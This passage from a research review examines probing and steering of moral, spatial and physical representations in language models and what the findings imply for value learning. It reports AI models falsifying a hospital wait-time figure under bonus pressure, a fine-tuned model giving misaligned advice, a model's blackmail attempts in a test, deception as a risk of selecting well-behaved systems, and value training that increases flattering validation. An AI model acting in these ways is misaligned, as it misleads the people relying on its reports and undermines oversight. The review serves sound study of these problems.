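These figures use the best layer for each dilemma, which inflates them, but the average over all layers of the 1B model gives a similar contrast (0.091 and 0.039). Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions (a mean cosine of 0.273) than dilemmas that don't (0.196). Some of this similarity may come from shared vocabulary, since two sets of stories about care will probably both mention pain and patients.

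A dilemma's direction reflects which foundations are in conflict, but the overlap is small. The dilemma directions are about as close to their own foundations as the foundations are to each other. The foundations have a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another, so a third foundation, such as loyalty, would typically score about 0.11 against the plane of care and authority.

### What fills the rest of a dilemma's direction

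Reblitz-Richardson argues that the remaining 88 per cent encodes the conflict, and that the model represents both moral claims before it produces a judgment. The main evidence is that the two foundations contribute about equally in 14 of the 15 cases. But care and authority might well also contribute equally in a story where they agree.

A simpler explanation is that the directions differ in style, since the foundation directions come from plain statements and the dilemma directions from very short stories. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations formed one cluster and the dilemmas another. Keeping only the part of each direction that the six foundations span removed this division, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to style. Adding the other four foundations to the plane raised the average score only from 0.091 to 0.109, so most of the remainder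 is unrelated to any of the six foundations.

A weakness of the style explanation is that contrasting each story with a neutral one in the same style should cancel out the style. But Reblitz-Richardson's automated checks on these pairs covered length, keywords and duplicates, so the neutral sentences may not have been equally story-like.

Much of the remainder may come from noise in the fitted directions rather than from conflict or style. Each dilemma direction is fitted on only 16 training pairs, half as many as a foundation direction. Suppose that, because of this noise, a fitted dilemma direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and a fitted foundation direction has a cosine of 0.8. A dilemma that was exactly the sum of its two foundations would then score only about 0.35. A score of 0.12 is considerably more impressive against that ceiling than against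 1.

The similarity between dilemmas also limits how much one common feature could explain. If every dilemma direction contained the same "conflict" or "story" component, the cosine between any two would be at least that component's share of each direction, unless their other parts pointed in opposing directions. Dilemmas that share no foundation have a mean cosine of 0.196, so a shared component can make up only about a fifth of each direction, or about two-fifths after correcting for the noise assumed above. The rest must be noise or specific to each set of 20 stories.

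Changing the dataset can leave an even larger remainder without any dilemma, so a large remainder alone doesn't show that the model encodes a conflict. In OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same moral foundation from plain statements and from the Moral Foundations Vignettes had a cosine of at most 0.21, so one explained no more than about 4 per cent of the other.

To separate conflict from style, researchers could write stories in which care and authority agree, such as one where a nurse gives a dying patient a painkiller on the doctor's orders. They could train a probe to tell these stories from the original dilemmas, in which the two concerns conflict, then test it on stories about loyalty and fairness. If the probe succeeded, the model would have a general representation of moral conflict.

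### Tying squares to colours

The projection score treats a sentence as a weighted sum of its parts, so it can't record who did what. A *tensor product* keeps that information by multiplying each role by whatever fills it.

In a simple example, the attacker role and the guard are both represented by the vector (1, 0), and the victim role and the prisoner by (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a role's vector by every entry of the vector for the person in that role gives a two-by-two grid. When the guard strikes the prisoner, the grids for the two roles add up to one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the prisoner strikes the guard, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the guard and prisoner vectors without their roles would give (1, 1) in both cases.

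Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this structure in a model trained on Othello games. Ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions to read its board, one for each of three states (empty, mine, yours) on each of 64 squares. Nothing in those directions records that "mine on D3" and "mine on D4" involve the same colour. The tensor probe instead learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each state, and a linear map that turns an activation into a grid B. It scores state *c* on square *s* as

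score = rₛᵀ B f_c

and picks the state with the highest score. This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with less than 60 per cent as many weights. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the 192 directions to the same size without separating squares from colours, accuracy was only 85 per cent.

The vectors learned for the squares were also arranged somewhat like a board. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it in the game. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in their vectors' similarity. They explained 24 per cent for a probe trained on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and colour had a random vector. Some of the layout therefore comes from the method and the typical positions in the game, and the rest comes from the model.

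Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim only that the model's directions can be factored as tensor products, not that the model computes them. The method also requires the researcher to know in advance which roles to look for. These are obvious in Othello, but a moral sentence might need an agent, an action, a victim and a motive. Nobody appears to have fitted such a probe to moral sentences. If one worked, the vector for "victim" would stay the same whether the victim was a widow or a prisoner.

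### Objects in their places

Much larger models show some evidence of such roles for physical scenes. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) describes "location IDs" in three models. These vectors tie an object to its position and don't depend on which object it is. In scenes with three objects, the IDs for left, middle and right lay in that order.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that process images as well as text. The middle layers of the language component represented spatial relations independently of the objects. But most of the spatial information came from the image-processing component, where it was spread across the background as well as the objects. The results may therefore not hold for models that learn from text alone. It is also uncertain whether they apply to moral roles, such as who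 betrayed whom, because pictures rarely show these.

### Comparing dilemmas with diagonals

The closest numerical comparison is with Tehenan and colleagues' spatial relations, which come from text alone. In the full activation space, diagonals such as "above and to the right" had an average cosine of 0.395 with the sum of their parts. Squaring that gives 0.16, the share of the diagonal's direction that the sum explains. The share is lower for combinations that involve depth. "Above and behind" had a cosine of 0.25, or 0.06 when squared. The equivalent share for moral dilemmas is 0.09 to 0.12. By this measure, moral combinations are not clearly less compositional than spatial ones, and neither kind is close to a simple sum.

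The two figures differ in more than their subject. The spatial sentences presumably name both relations explicitly, which should make their sum easier to find. The moral score allows any mixture of the two foundations, which should make it higher than a fixed sum would. Tehenan and colleagues also report no mismatched baseline, such as how well "below" plus "left" explains "above and to the right", so part of their 0.16 may reflect what all spatial sentences have in common.

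A fairer comparison of how models combine meanings would pair the judge and prisoner example with a physical one of the same design. "The stone sank" and "The cork floated" describe what normally happens, while "The stone floated" and "The cork sank" do not, and again no single word reveals the answer. Researchers could train one probe on moral sentences like these and another on physical ones, using the same model, and test both on new words. If only the physical probe worked, the model's moral knowledge would resemble a list of good and bad words more than its physical knowledge does.

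## Whether the model uses what it encodes

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Steering shows whether shifting the activations along a direction is enough to change an answer. Removing a direction, or a component such as an attention head, shows whether the model needs it to give its usual answer.

Both tests need controls, because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output. Researchers can compare a moral direction with random directions of the same length, and check that steering does not change answers to unrelated questions. Without the second check, a direction that makes the model say "yes" to everything would look like a direction for moral approval. They also need to measure general ability, since a badly disrupted model gives strange answers to all questions, including moral ones.

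Liga and colleagues removed the ten attention heads that mattered most for moral answers in each of 14 models by replacing the heads' output with its average. As a control, they did the same to random sets of ten heads. They tested the models on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark that they had not used to choose the heads. Removing the chosen heads reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. The result was less consistent when the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B". Removing the chosen heads still weakened the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24 per cent, but it had a larger effect than every random set in only six of the 14 models.

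### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models along the directions for the five moral foundations while the models answered a standard moral questionnaire. Each item has a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers computed the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the five numbers. They expressed the strength of the push as

ρ = α / r

where α is the length of the added vector and r is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They tried seven values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose in nearly a straight line as ρ increased.

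This count is less impressive than it looks, because a random direction might often pass the same search. For each combination, Yu and colleagues took the layers where a straight line fitted well and picked the one with the steepest upward slope, so the 68 successes are combinations in which at least one layer passed. Small pushes tend to have roughly linear effects whatever their direction, and a random direction would presumably raise the score at about half of the layers.

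The slopes are more informative. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42, so the strongest push raised the score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. In the tuned Mistral-7B, the slope was 2.62, for a rise of about 0.52 points. These shifts are modest but real, and the push reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most about two percentage points in the 11 models tested. Doubling the push lowered scores by up to five points.

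Yu and colleagues also steered with sparse features, the finer units they had found with sparse autoencoders. For each foundation, they steered along the sum of the ten feature vectors closest to its direction. In 17 of 20 cases, this changed the questionnaire results more than steering along the whole direction did. But in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it also lowered the MMLU score by about 3.4 points, compared with less than one point for the whole direction, so some of the extra effect in that model may come from disturbing it more.

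The 68 successes also count only the score for the matching foundation. A direction that raised every rating, as the valence-assent axis might, would therefore count as a success for all five foundations. Results from a second questionnaire, on general human values, are partial evidence against this possibility. Yu and colleagues corrected its scores for a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, and steering still shifted them in ways that fit theories of how values relate to moral foundations. Steering also reproduced the link that psychologists find between conservative politics and the foundations that bind groups.

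### What a questionnaire shows about conduct

These results show that moral directions can affect what a model reports valuing, but not that the model would act differently. A model could rate honesty higher on a questionnaire and still falsify a report when it had something to gain.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this gap without steering, using 248 scenarios with some pressure to do wrong. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting a wait under 30 minutes. The study asked the model in one conversation which option Dana should choose, and in another to choose as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

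In the scenarios that passed the screening, about one time in five this model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in versions with the pressure removed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed this gap. Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same Llama-3.1 base model, showed no detectable gap. Two models with the same pretraining can thus differ in whether they act on their own judgments.

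Part of the gap may arise because the models reasoned in writing before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. The versions without pressure used the same formats, so this difference alone can't explain why the gap grew under pressure. But when the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before choosing, their choices moved back towards their judgments. Choosing from a short list of options is also only a rough measure of conduct. A useful next step would be to steer a model along Yu and colleagues' directions while it acts as Dana, then count how often it enters the true figure.

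### Framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version to see when moral information begins to affect verdicts. They took 100 dilemmas from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and neutral accounts of each. They asked Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified.

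At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation for condemning accounts from the average for sympathetic ones to get a framing direction. They compared it with a verdict direction, the difference between the vectors the model uses to produce "Yes" and "No".

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of framing and verdict directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
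| Average change in verdict, sympathetic minus condemning | 0.04 | 12.18 |

The last row is in log-odds of "Yes" against "No". In the tuned model, a sympathetic account turned a firm "no" into roughly even odds on average. In the base model, framing made no measurable difference to the answer, although a probe could detect the framing almost as well as in the tuned model.

Konrad and colleagues emphasise that the cosine is 8.4 times larger in the tuned model. This ratio is unreliable because the base model's cosine is close to what unrelated directions would give, and dividing by a number near zero can produce almost any ratio. The tuned model's cosine of 0.31 is better evidence. It means the two directions are about 72 degrees apart, so most of the framing direction is still unrelated to "Yes" or "No".

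Interventions on the tuned model support the claim that it uses framing. At layer 20, replacing the final activation for a sympathetic account with the one for the condemning account reproduced 89 per cent of the natural difference in verdict, and the reverse swap reproduced 52 per cent. Averaging out ten attention heads reduced the effect of framing by 59 per cent, while averaging out ten random heads did not reduce it. However, 59 per cent is probably too high, because Konrad and colleagues used the same 100 dilemmas to choose the heads and chose them for their contribution to "Yes" over "No".

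A single direction seems to account for little of this effect. *Shingeki no Features*, a related project on Gemma 3 4B, found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the difference in verdicts. But when Konrad and colleagues removed four dimensions of framing at layer 20, after taking out any overlap with the verdict direction, the difference shrank by 82 per cent. Removing random sets of four dimensions shrank it by at most 23 per cent. The model may therefore use several aspects of framing that the average direction misses.

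### Whether base models use moral information

Base models may still use moral knowledge, because this result has other possible explanations. The framing probe may detect who is speaking rather than anything moral. In one dilemma about mass killing, the perpetrator narrates the sympathetic account and a refugee boy threatened by the killing narrates the condemning one. A base model could encode the change of narrator without treating it as a reason to change its verdict, and keeping the same verdict might even be the better response. A base model may also not treat the question as a request for a verdict, because it was trained to continue text rather than to answer questions.

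Other interventions did affect moral answers in base models. At least 33 of Yu and colleagues' 68 successes came from base models, and Liga and colleagues also shifted such models' moral judgments. Liga and colleagues' models favoured positive words for the better act in 94 to 97 per cent of pairs, even when the prompt was only a phrase followed by "is", with no request for a verdict. Instruction tuning may make a model's explicit "Yes" or "No" depend on how a story is told, while some use of moral content comes from pretraining.

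Yu and colleagues' results also argue against a single effect of tuning. The table shows how it changed their measures in three model families.

| Family | Separation of moral from social-norm texts | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stronger for care (+0.35) | slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | stronger for sanctity (+0.25) | slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | weaker for all five foundations | slope fell to between a half and a quarter |

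The tuned Qwen models were among the most easily swayed by Konrad and colleagues' framings, with average changes in verdict of 15.3 to 17.8 in the 7B, 14B and 32B versions. One might expect them to be hard to sway if the response to steering measured how much a model's moral verdicts depend on its moral representations. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B, whose slope had more than tripled, had the smallest average change of the ten tuned models, at 3.6. The two studies used different questions and scales, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that "tuning strengthens moral representations" is too broad a claim. Konrad and colleagues' direct comparison also covers only one base model.

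### Abstract values and concrete decisions

A model might define equality well without applying the idea to a particular case. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six open models, using only abstract descriptions of ten values. These included equality, integrity and courage, but also rest and satiety, which are not really moral values. The probes also detected the matching value in stories about concrete events and in written reasoning about decisions.

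Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards a value made the models more likely to judge that an event involved it and to choose the option that expressed it, but didn't change their judgments about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors.

The researchers also raise a simpler explanation, which is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas concrete cases with very one-sided answers had been excluded. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer. A probability of 0.50 then rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. The same steering would therefore seem to have a large effect on the concrete cases and almost none on the abstract ones. Comparing changes in log-odds, or using abstract descriptions that the models found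 ambiguous, would show whether steering really affects the two kinds of case differently.

The transfer from abstract descriptions to decisions is the more valuable finding because it suggests that a moral direction can affect choices worded differently from the texts used to find it. But if directions for rest and satiety work equally well, this is a general property of how models represent what people care about, not one specific to moral values.

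### Switching between ethical theories

Researchers can also try to change the kind of moral reasoning a model gives. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked for places in the network where processing related to different ethical theories merges and then separates. Blocking the unwanted branches alone increased reasoning of the desired kind. To control the balance more finely, they found a pair of directions at each branch point that distinguish utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their outcomes, from deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties. They then made the smallest change to the activation needed to produce the mixture a user requested. On real-life dilemmas, this method reliably produced the requested balance and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

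Being able to control which moral theory a model invokes doesn't mean the model has separate machinery for each theory's verdicts. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that, in 13 open models, each of six moral systems had its own direction, but the directions could partly substitute for one another in producing moral judgments. The directions lay in a small shared space for endorsement. Base models already had this space, and supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of the training that follows, reshaped it. This fits with Liga and colleagues' finding that moral verdicts depend mostly on general evaluation. Liga and colleagues also steered models along the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other standards. This made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral when asked, but it lowered evaluations of every kind, not only moral ones.

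Steering towards a theory also has less predictable effects in some models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four written steps, and found that the dominant theory changed in more than half of the transitions between steps. They could decode the theories from activations, most clearly at layer 63 of Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of Qwen2.5-72B. Steering strengthened the relationship between consistent reasoning and accuracy in Qwen but erased it in Llama. They estimated that steering could reduce switching between theories by at most 6.7 to 8.9 per cent, which suggests that a theory may be hard to control even when a probe can decode it.

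A strong steering effect doesn't establish what a direction represents. Shi reports that steering along the direction that separates rule-based from outcome-based questions had an effect of more than one standard deviation, but the probe for the same distinction had largely failed when Shi reworded the questions. The model may respond strongly to a direction that mainly encodes the wording of a template.

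### Moving objects in a described scene

For physical knowledge, Tehenan and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct along their directions for spatial relations. They added a direction at the last token of the prompt, asked where an object was, and checked whether the answer contained the intended word. In 100 trials for each relation, steering succeeded every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind", an overall rate of 74.3 per cent.

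Steering failed for "behind" even though, after projection onto three components, its direction was nearly the exact opposite of "in front". So an orderly arrangement in a few dimensions is a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several words, but this doesn't explain why the single word "behind" did much worse.

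Steering may also have succeeded simply by making the word "above" more likely, without changing the model's representation of the cup's position. The researchers derived the directions from sentences that named the relations, added the directions just before the answer, and scored the answer by the same words. The main results include no comparison with random directions, and a model that tended to answer "above" even without steering would score well on that relation.

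A harder test would check whether steering also changes the model's answers about what follows from an object's new position. Suppose a story puts a cup below a shelf, and steering changes the model's answer to "above". The model should then also answer that the shelf is below the cup, and that the cup could land on the shelf if it fell. If those other answers didn't change, the intervention would have changed only the model's choice of words.

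### Physical laws in a language model

*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model uses physical knowledge. It examines how Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, encodes the mechanisms that govern how materials behave. Physical mechanisms and comparisons between numbers explained equally well how the model's activations grouped questions.

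They therefore used pairs of prompts that differed only in the direction of a physical change, such as whether a metal was heated or cooled. They tested whether the difference between the two activations matched the law relating the change to its result. The difference had the right orientation for 39 of 40 laws, while classifiers that used only the words were near chance. These pairs are the physical counterpart of the minimal pairs researchers use to study moral knowledge, and this experiment rules out a word-based explanation better than the spatial one does.

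In all 12 matched cases, interventions moved the model's answers in the intended direction, towards or away from the physically correct result. Activations copied from one prompt to another could also change the model's decisions about other mechanisms and in other answer formats. This suggests that the copied activations partly carried a general signal for which answer to give, such as "increases" or "decreases", instead of knowledge of a particular law. The questions were about engineering, so the result may not carry over to physical commonsense, such as whether a boy can lift a cathedral.

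### How far the effects can be compared

The effect sizes are mostly in different units. A shift of half a point on a questionnaire can't be ranked against a 74 per cent success rate at producing a spatial word, and success in 12 out of 12 cases shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Experiments by Konrad and colleagues and by Liga and colleagues each removed ten heads, but both concerned moral answers, so they can't be used to compare moral with physical knowledge. Only Liga and colleagues chose the heads on separate data.

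Researchers could put both domains on one scale by measuring how much of a natural difference an intervention reproduces:

R = (answer after the swap − original answer) / (answer to the other prompt − original answer)

R is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the whole difference. Konrad and colleagues' figures of 52 and 89 per cent are values of R for moral framing. To get a value for physical commonsense from the same model, researchers could swap activations between prompts about an anvil and a balloon and measure the odds of "heavy" against "light". They should swap either whole activations in both domains or single directions in both, because a whole activation carries far more information than a single direction.

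Measuring what else an intervention changes would be at least as useful. Moral directions also shift judgments of prudence and manners, but the materials-science interventions spread from one mechanism to another too. This kind of spread may therefore not set moral knowledge apart from a model's knowledge of weight or position. If swapping an anvil for a balloon also changed a model's answers about temperature, the spread among moral verdicts could reflect how models produce answers in general.

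## What the differences mean for value learning

In the most hopeful version of value learning, a model acquires a concept of human values by learning to predict human writing, before anyone collects any feedback. Further training then only has to get the model to act on that concept.

### Alignment by default

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and gave it about a 10 per cent chance of working. He starts with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a group of people, which could predict everything they would praise or condemn. The simulation would contain their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest would contain trees but no simple variable for "tree".

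Neural networks trained to predict often contain a neuron or a direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about an object that matters far away from it and drops the rest. The position of each cell in an oak, for example, makes no difference to someone across the field. Because a network can't track every detail, it will tend to learn such summaries. Wentworth expected human values to be part of the summary for "human", just as a branching pattern is part of the summary for "tree". He put the chance that predictive training produces a simple encoding of human values at about 70 per cent.

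The second step is training on human feedback, which is a proxy for what people want, since raters make mistakes and can be fooled. If the feedback is too noisy for a system to learn the raters' quirks, the easiest way to predict their ratings may be to use the concept of human values it already has. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the first succeeds, or 7 to 14 per cent for both steps together. The data would have to be good enough to favour human values but too poor to reveal how people had collected it, and Wentworth conceded that no data may meet both conditions.

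Probing results are mainly relevant to the first step, and they only partly support it. Researchers have found directions for moral concerns and verdicts, even in base models. But in Liga and colleagues' experiments, the direction behind moral verdicts also shifted judgments of prudence, manners and good fortune. If a developer trained a system to pursue whatever lies along that direction, the target would be "good" in a very broad sense.

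### Values and the things people value

Wentworth later narrowed the claim to say that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, while remaining agnostic about the values themselves. People care about children, homes and pain, and anything that predicts the human world well needs concepts for these. Having those concepts doesn't settle how much pain is worth bearing to save a home. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" as a whole, but possibly only in environments made up mostly of human minds.

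A reply to Wentworth illustrates the two claims with shapes. Any civilisation would probably have a concept of a sphere, but only one that had dealt with people would have a concept of the human body's shape. A language model learns from human writing, so it could well encode what people approve of even if no alien would have that concept. That would be enough for many alignment proposals, although there may be several equally valid ways to describe one person's values, and more ways to combine the values of different people.

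The stronger results for physical knowledge fit the narrower claim. An object's weight, its position and what could happen to it are inputs to moral judgment, and a model could encode all of them well without giving them the same importance people do.

### Different models, different starting values

If training on text gave every model the same concept of human values, the same feedback should teach different models the same values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored "Love" highest and one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same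 developer had trained both on the same preferences.

Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words for individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words for relationships higher. When the prompts asked for something good, the Llama-based models also favoured words for authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. The base models' word probabilities already showed the split between achievement and relationships.

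Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. They needed roughly 100,000 pairs of answers to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together, and a Qwen version trained on that many still differed from both.

The starting model matters twice. In theory, training against a reward r changes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x like this:

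P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If the base model gives "freedom" three times the probability of "love" and the reward is the same for both, the tuned model keeps that ratio. The reward itself also comes from a model with leanings of its own.

These results count against the idea that feedback only has to point to a concept the model already has, because the starting model affects the result of training. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models share a concept of human values. People value both love and freedom, so two models could encode much the same values and differ in which word comes first.

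### Learning from human-like similarities

A model may be able to learn human values quickly, even without a ready-made concept of them, if it treats as similar the actions that people consider similar. For example, a household robot that loses points for stealing sweets should infer that stealing a bicycle is also bad, not that eating sweets is bad. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions adapted from the justice part of the ETHICS benchmark.

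People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and also judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers obtained similarity scores from 20 language and embedding models as well. A simple learning program received one model's similarities and chose actions from half of the list for 1,000 rounds, getting a noisy human rating as a reward each time. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. In simplified form, its predictions for the new actions are

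ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the ratings it has received, K the similarities among the actions already rated, and K* the similarities between those actions and the new ones.

The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the higher the rewards and the fewer immoral actions the program took. Mistakes in K* did more damage than mistakes in K, as Wynn and colleagues had predicted. The exception was an action's difficulty, where human-like similarities didn't significantly help with new actions. The researchers suggest that difficulty depends on each person's abilities. In a control test, the reward was the number of characters in the description, and human similarities were no longer the best choice.

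This is encouraging for value learning, but it doesn't show that the benefit is specific to morality. Human-like similarities would presumably also help a program learn the weights of objects, but nobody tested a physical property. Models with more human-like similarities may also just be better models overall, which could explain the result. Wynn and colleagues deliberately corrupted the similarities in a simulation and got the expected results, but these were nearly guaranteed because the uncorrupted similarities had been computed from the moral scores themselves. In that simulation, using similarities that were too far from the correct ones was worse than using none.

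### Encoding a value without acting on it

A common objection to alignment by default is that a system can represent a value without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people. Konrad and colleagues' base model encoded whether an account was sympathetic, but this did not change its verdict. Other models chose actions they had judged to be wrong.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more direct example. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers on their test rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. They then steered the fine-tuned model along an honesty direction taken from the original model. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per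 cent, higher than before fine-tuning, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of the answers were still misaligned.

A defender of alignment by default can reply that the model kept the concept and only the concept's link to behaviour weakened, which is a smaller problem than a missing concept. The experiment gives this reply some support. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model still encoded honesty along the same direction, but the experiment doesn't establish this, since later layers may respond to an added direction that the model no longer uses. They could check this by fitting a new honesty direction in the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the old one.

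### Disputed labels

No outside measurement can check a moral label the way a scale can check a weight, and people can disagree even about whether a text expresses a value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled answers with one of 15 values, and three annotators read 100 answers for each value. In 46 per cent of cases, the annotators disagreed about whether any of the listed values was present. At least one annotator found violence in 99 per cent of the answers labelled as violent, but empathy in only 38 per cent of those labelled as empathetic.

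The figure for violence suggests that some value-laden concepts are nearly as easy to label as physical ones. Wentworth's argument even depends on some noise in the labels. But real disagreement doesn't cancel out with enough data, as random mistakes tend to. If two-thirds of the raters value obedience and one-third don't, more data from the same raters will only teach the majority's view more precisely.

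### Optimising against a moral score

A learned moral score may work well on ordinary text and fail when a system searches for whatever scores highest. This is a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimise for it. Suppose the score is s = v + e, where v is how good an answer really is and e is an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true value of answers with score s is

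E[v | s] = s · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v² and σ_e² are the variances of v and e. If these are equal, only half of a very high score is real, and the rest is error. This is a mild case, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. A system that writes its own answers can do worse by discovering what produces the errors. If the score responds to words such as "compassion", for instance, the system can raise it by using them more often.

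A probe for weight would have the same weakness, but someone could weigh the objects it rated heaviest. For moral scores, the nearest equivalent is careful human judgment, which a persuasive answer can also mislead. Wentworth replies that developers could try many training objectives and keep the systems that behave well, but names deception as the main way this would fail, because this approach selects for systems that *look* as if they are doing what people want.

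The risk increases with how strongly the system optimizes for the score. Errors in the score can do little harm when it is only used to choose the better of two drafts, but they can do much more when a model is trained against it for thousands of steps.

### Comparing answers

The way moral probes fail also affects how developers should use them. Reblitz-Richardson's probe directions ranked texts better than they sorted them by a cut-off, so they suit comparisons between answers better than filters. A standard way to train on preferences uses only the difference between two scores:

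P(A is preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

If an unfamiliar style adds the same amount to both scores, the difference between them stays the same, but the added amount can push a score across a filter's fixed cut-off.

Comparing two answers by their scores works only if the answers are alike in style and topic. A blunt refusal and a long story may differ in score for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. The directions that ranked well also detect whether a text concerns morality, so using them as a reward could produce a model that moralises more without behaving better. For preference training, developers would need a direction that tracks moral verdicts and passes the same tests.

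### Rules and stories

Developers also have to choose what kind of moral text to train on. Reblitz-Richardson compared stories, repeated moral statements and Darwin, and only the probes' tolerance to noise distinguished the repeated statements from the other two. The advantage of stories over repeated statements was 1.34 before the scale of the activations was corrected and 0.44 afterwards, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.91.

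The corrected result is marginal, since the interval includes differences too small to matter. It also comes from a single small model, apparently with one training run for each kind of text, so repeating the runs could change it. Darwin's prose, chosen because it was not about morality, did at least as well as the stories. These results suggest that repetition may have done some harm, and they show no sign that the stories helped.

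Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to memorisation. The model's prediction error on the repeated statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0 during training, but on the stories it fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. If that explanation is right, the effect has little to do with morality, and training on thousands of sentences such as "Anvils are heavy" should make a model's encoding of weight more fragile too.

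Behavioural evidence points in a similar direction. On its Alignment Science blog in May 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate, automated audits. Training on documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, together with fiction about AI systems that behave admirably, carried over better to unfamiliar situations. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, adds that the company attributes an earlier model's blackmail attempts in a test mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil.

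These results suggest that explanation and variety work better than drill. They don't show that stories as such work better than rules, because a document that sets out principles is closer to a set of rules than to a story.

### Side effects of training on chosen values

Arora and colleagues used their 15 sets of labelled answers to train eight open models, one value at a time, to prefer answers that express the value. The models then wrote texts on 212 political issues. With both training and an instruction to express the value, the models expressed it in 19 to 56 per cent of their texts on average, up from 1 to 3 per cent before. In instruction-tuned models, training without the instruction made little difference.

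Other behaviour changed along with the chosen value:

- Related values appeared. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity expressed innovation.
- Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, and training for violence or deception made them refuse fewer.
- Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did.
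- Every value made the models more empathetic in tone and more inclined to validate what the user had said.

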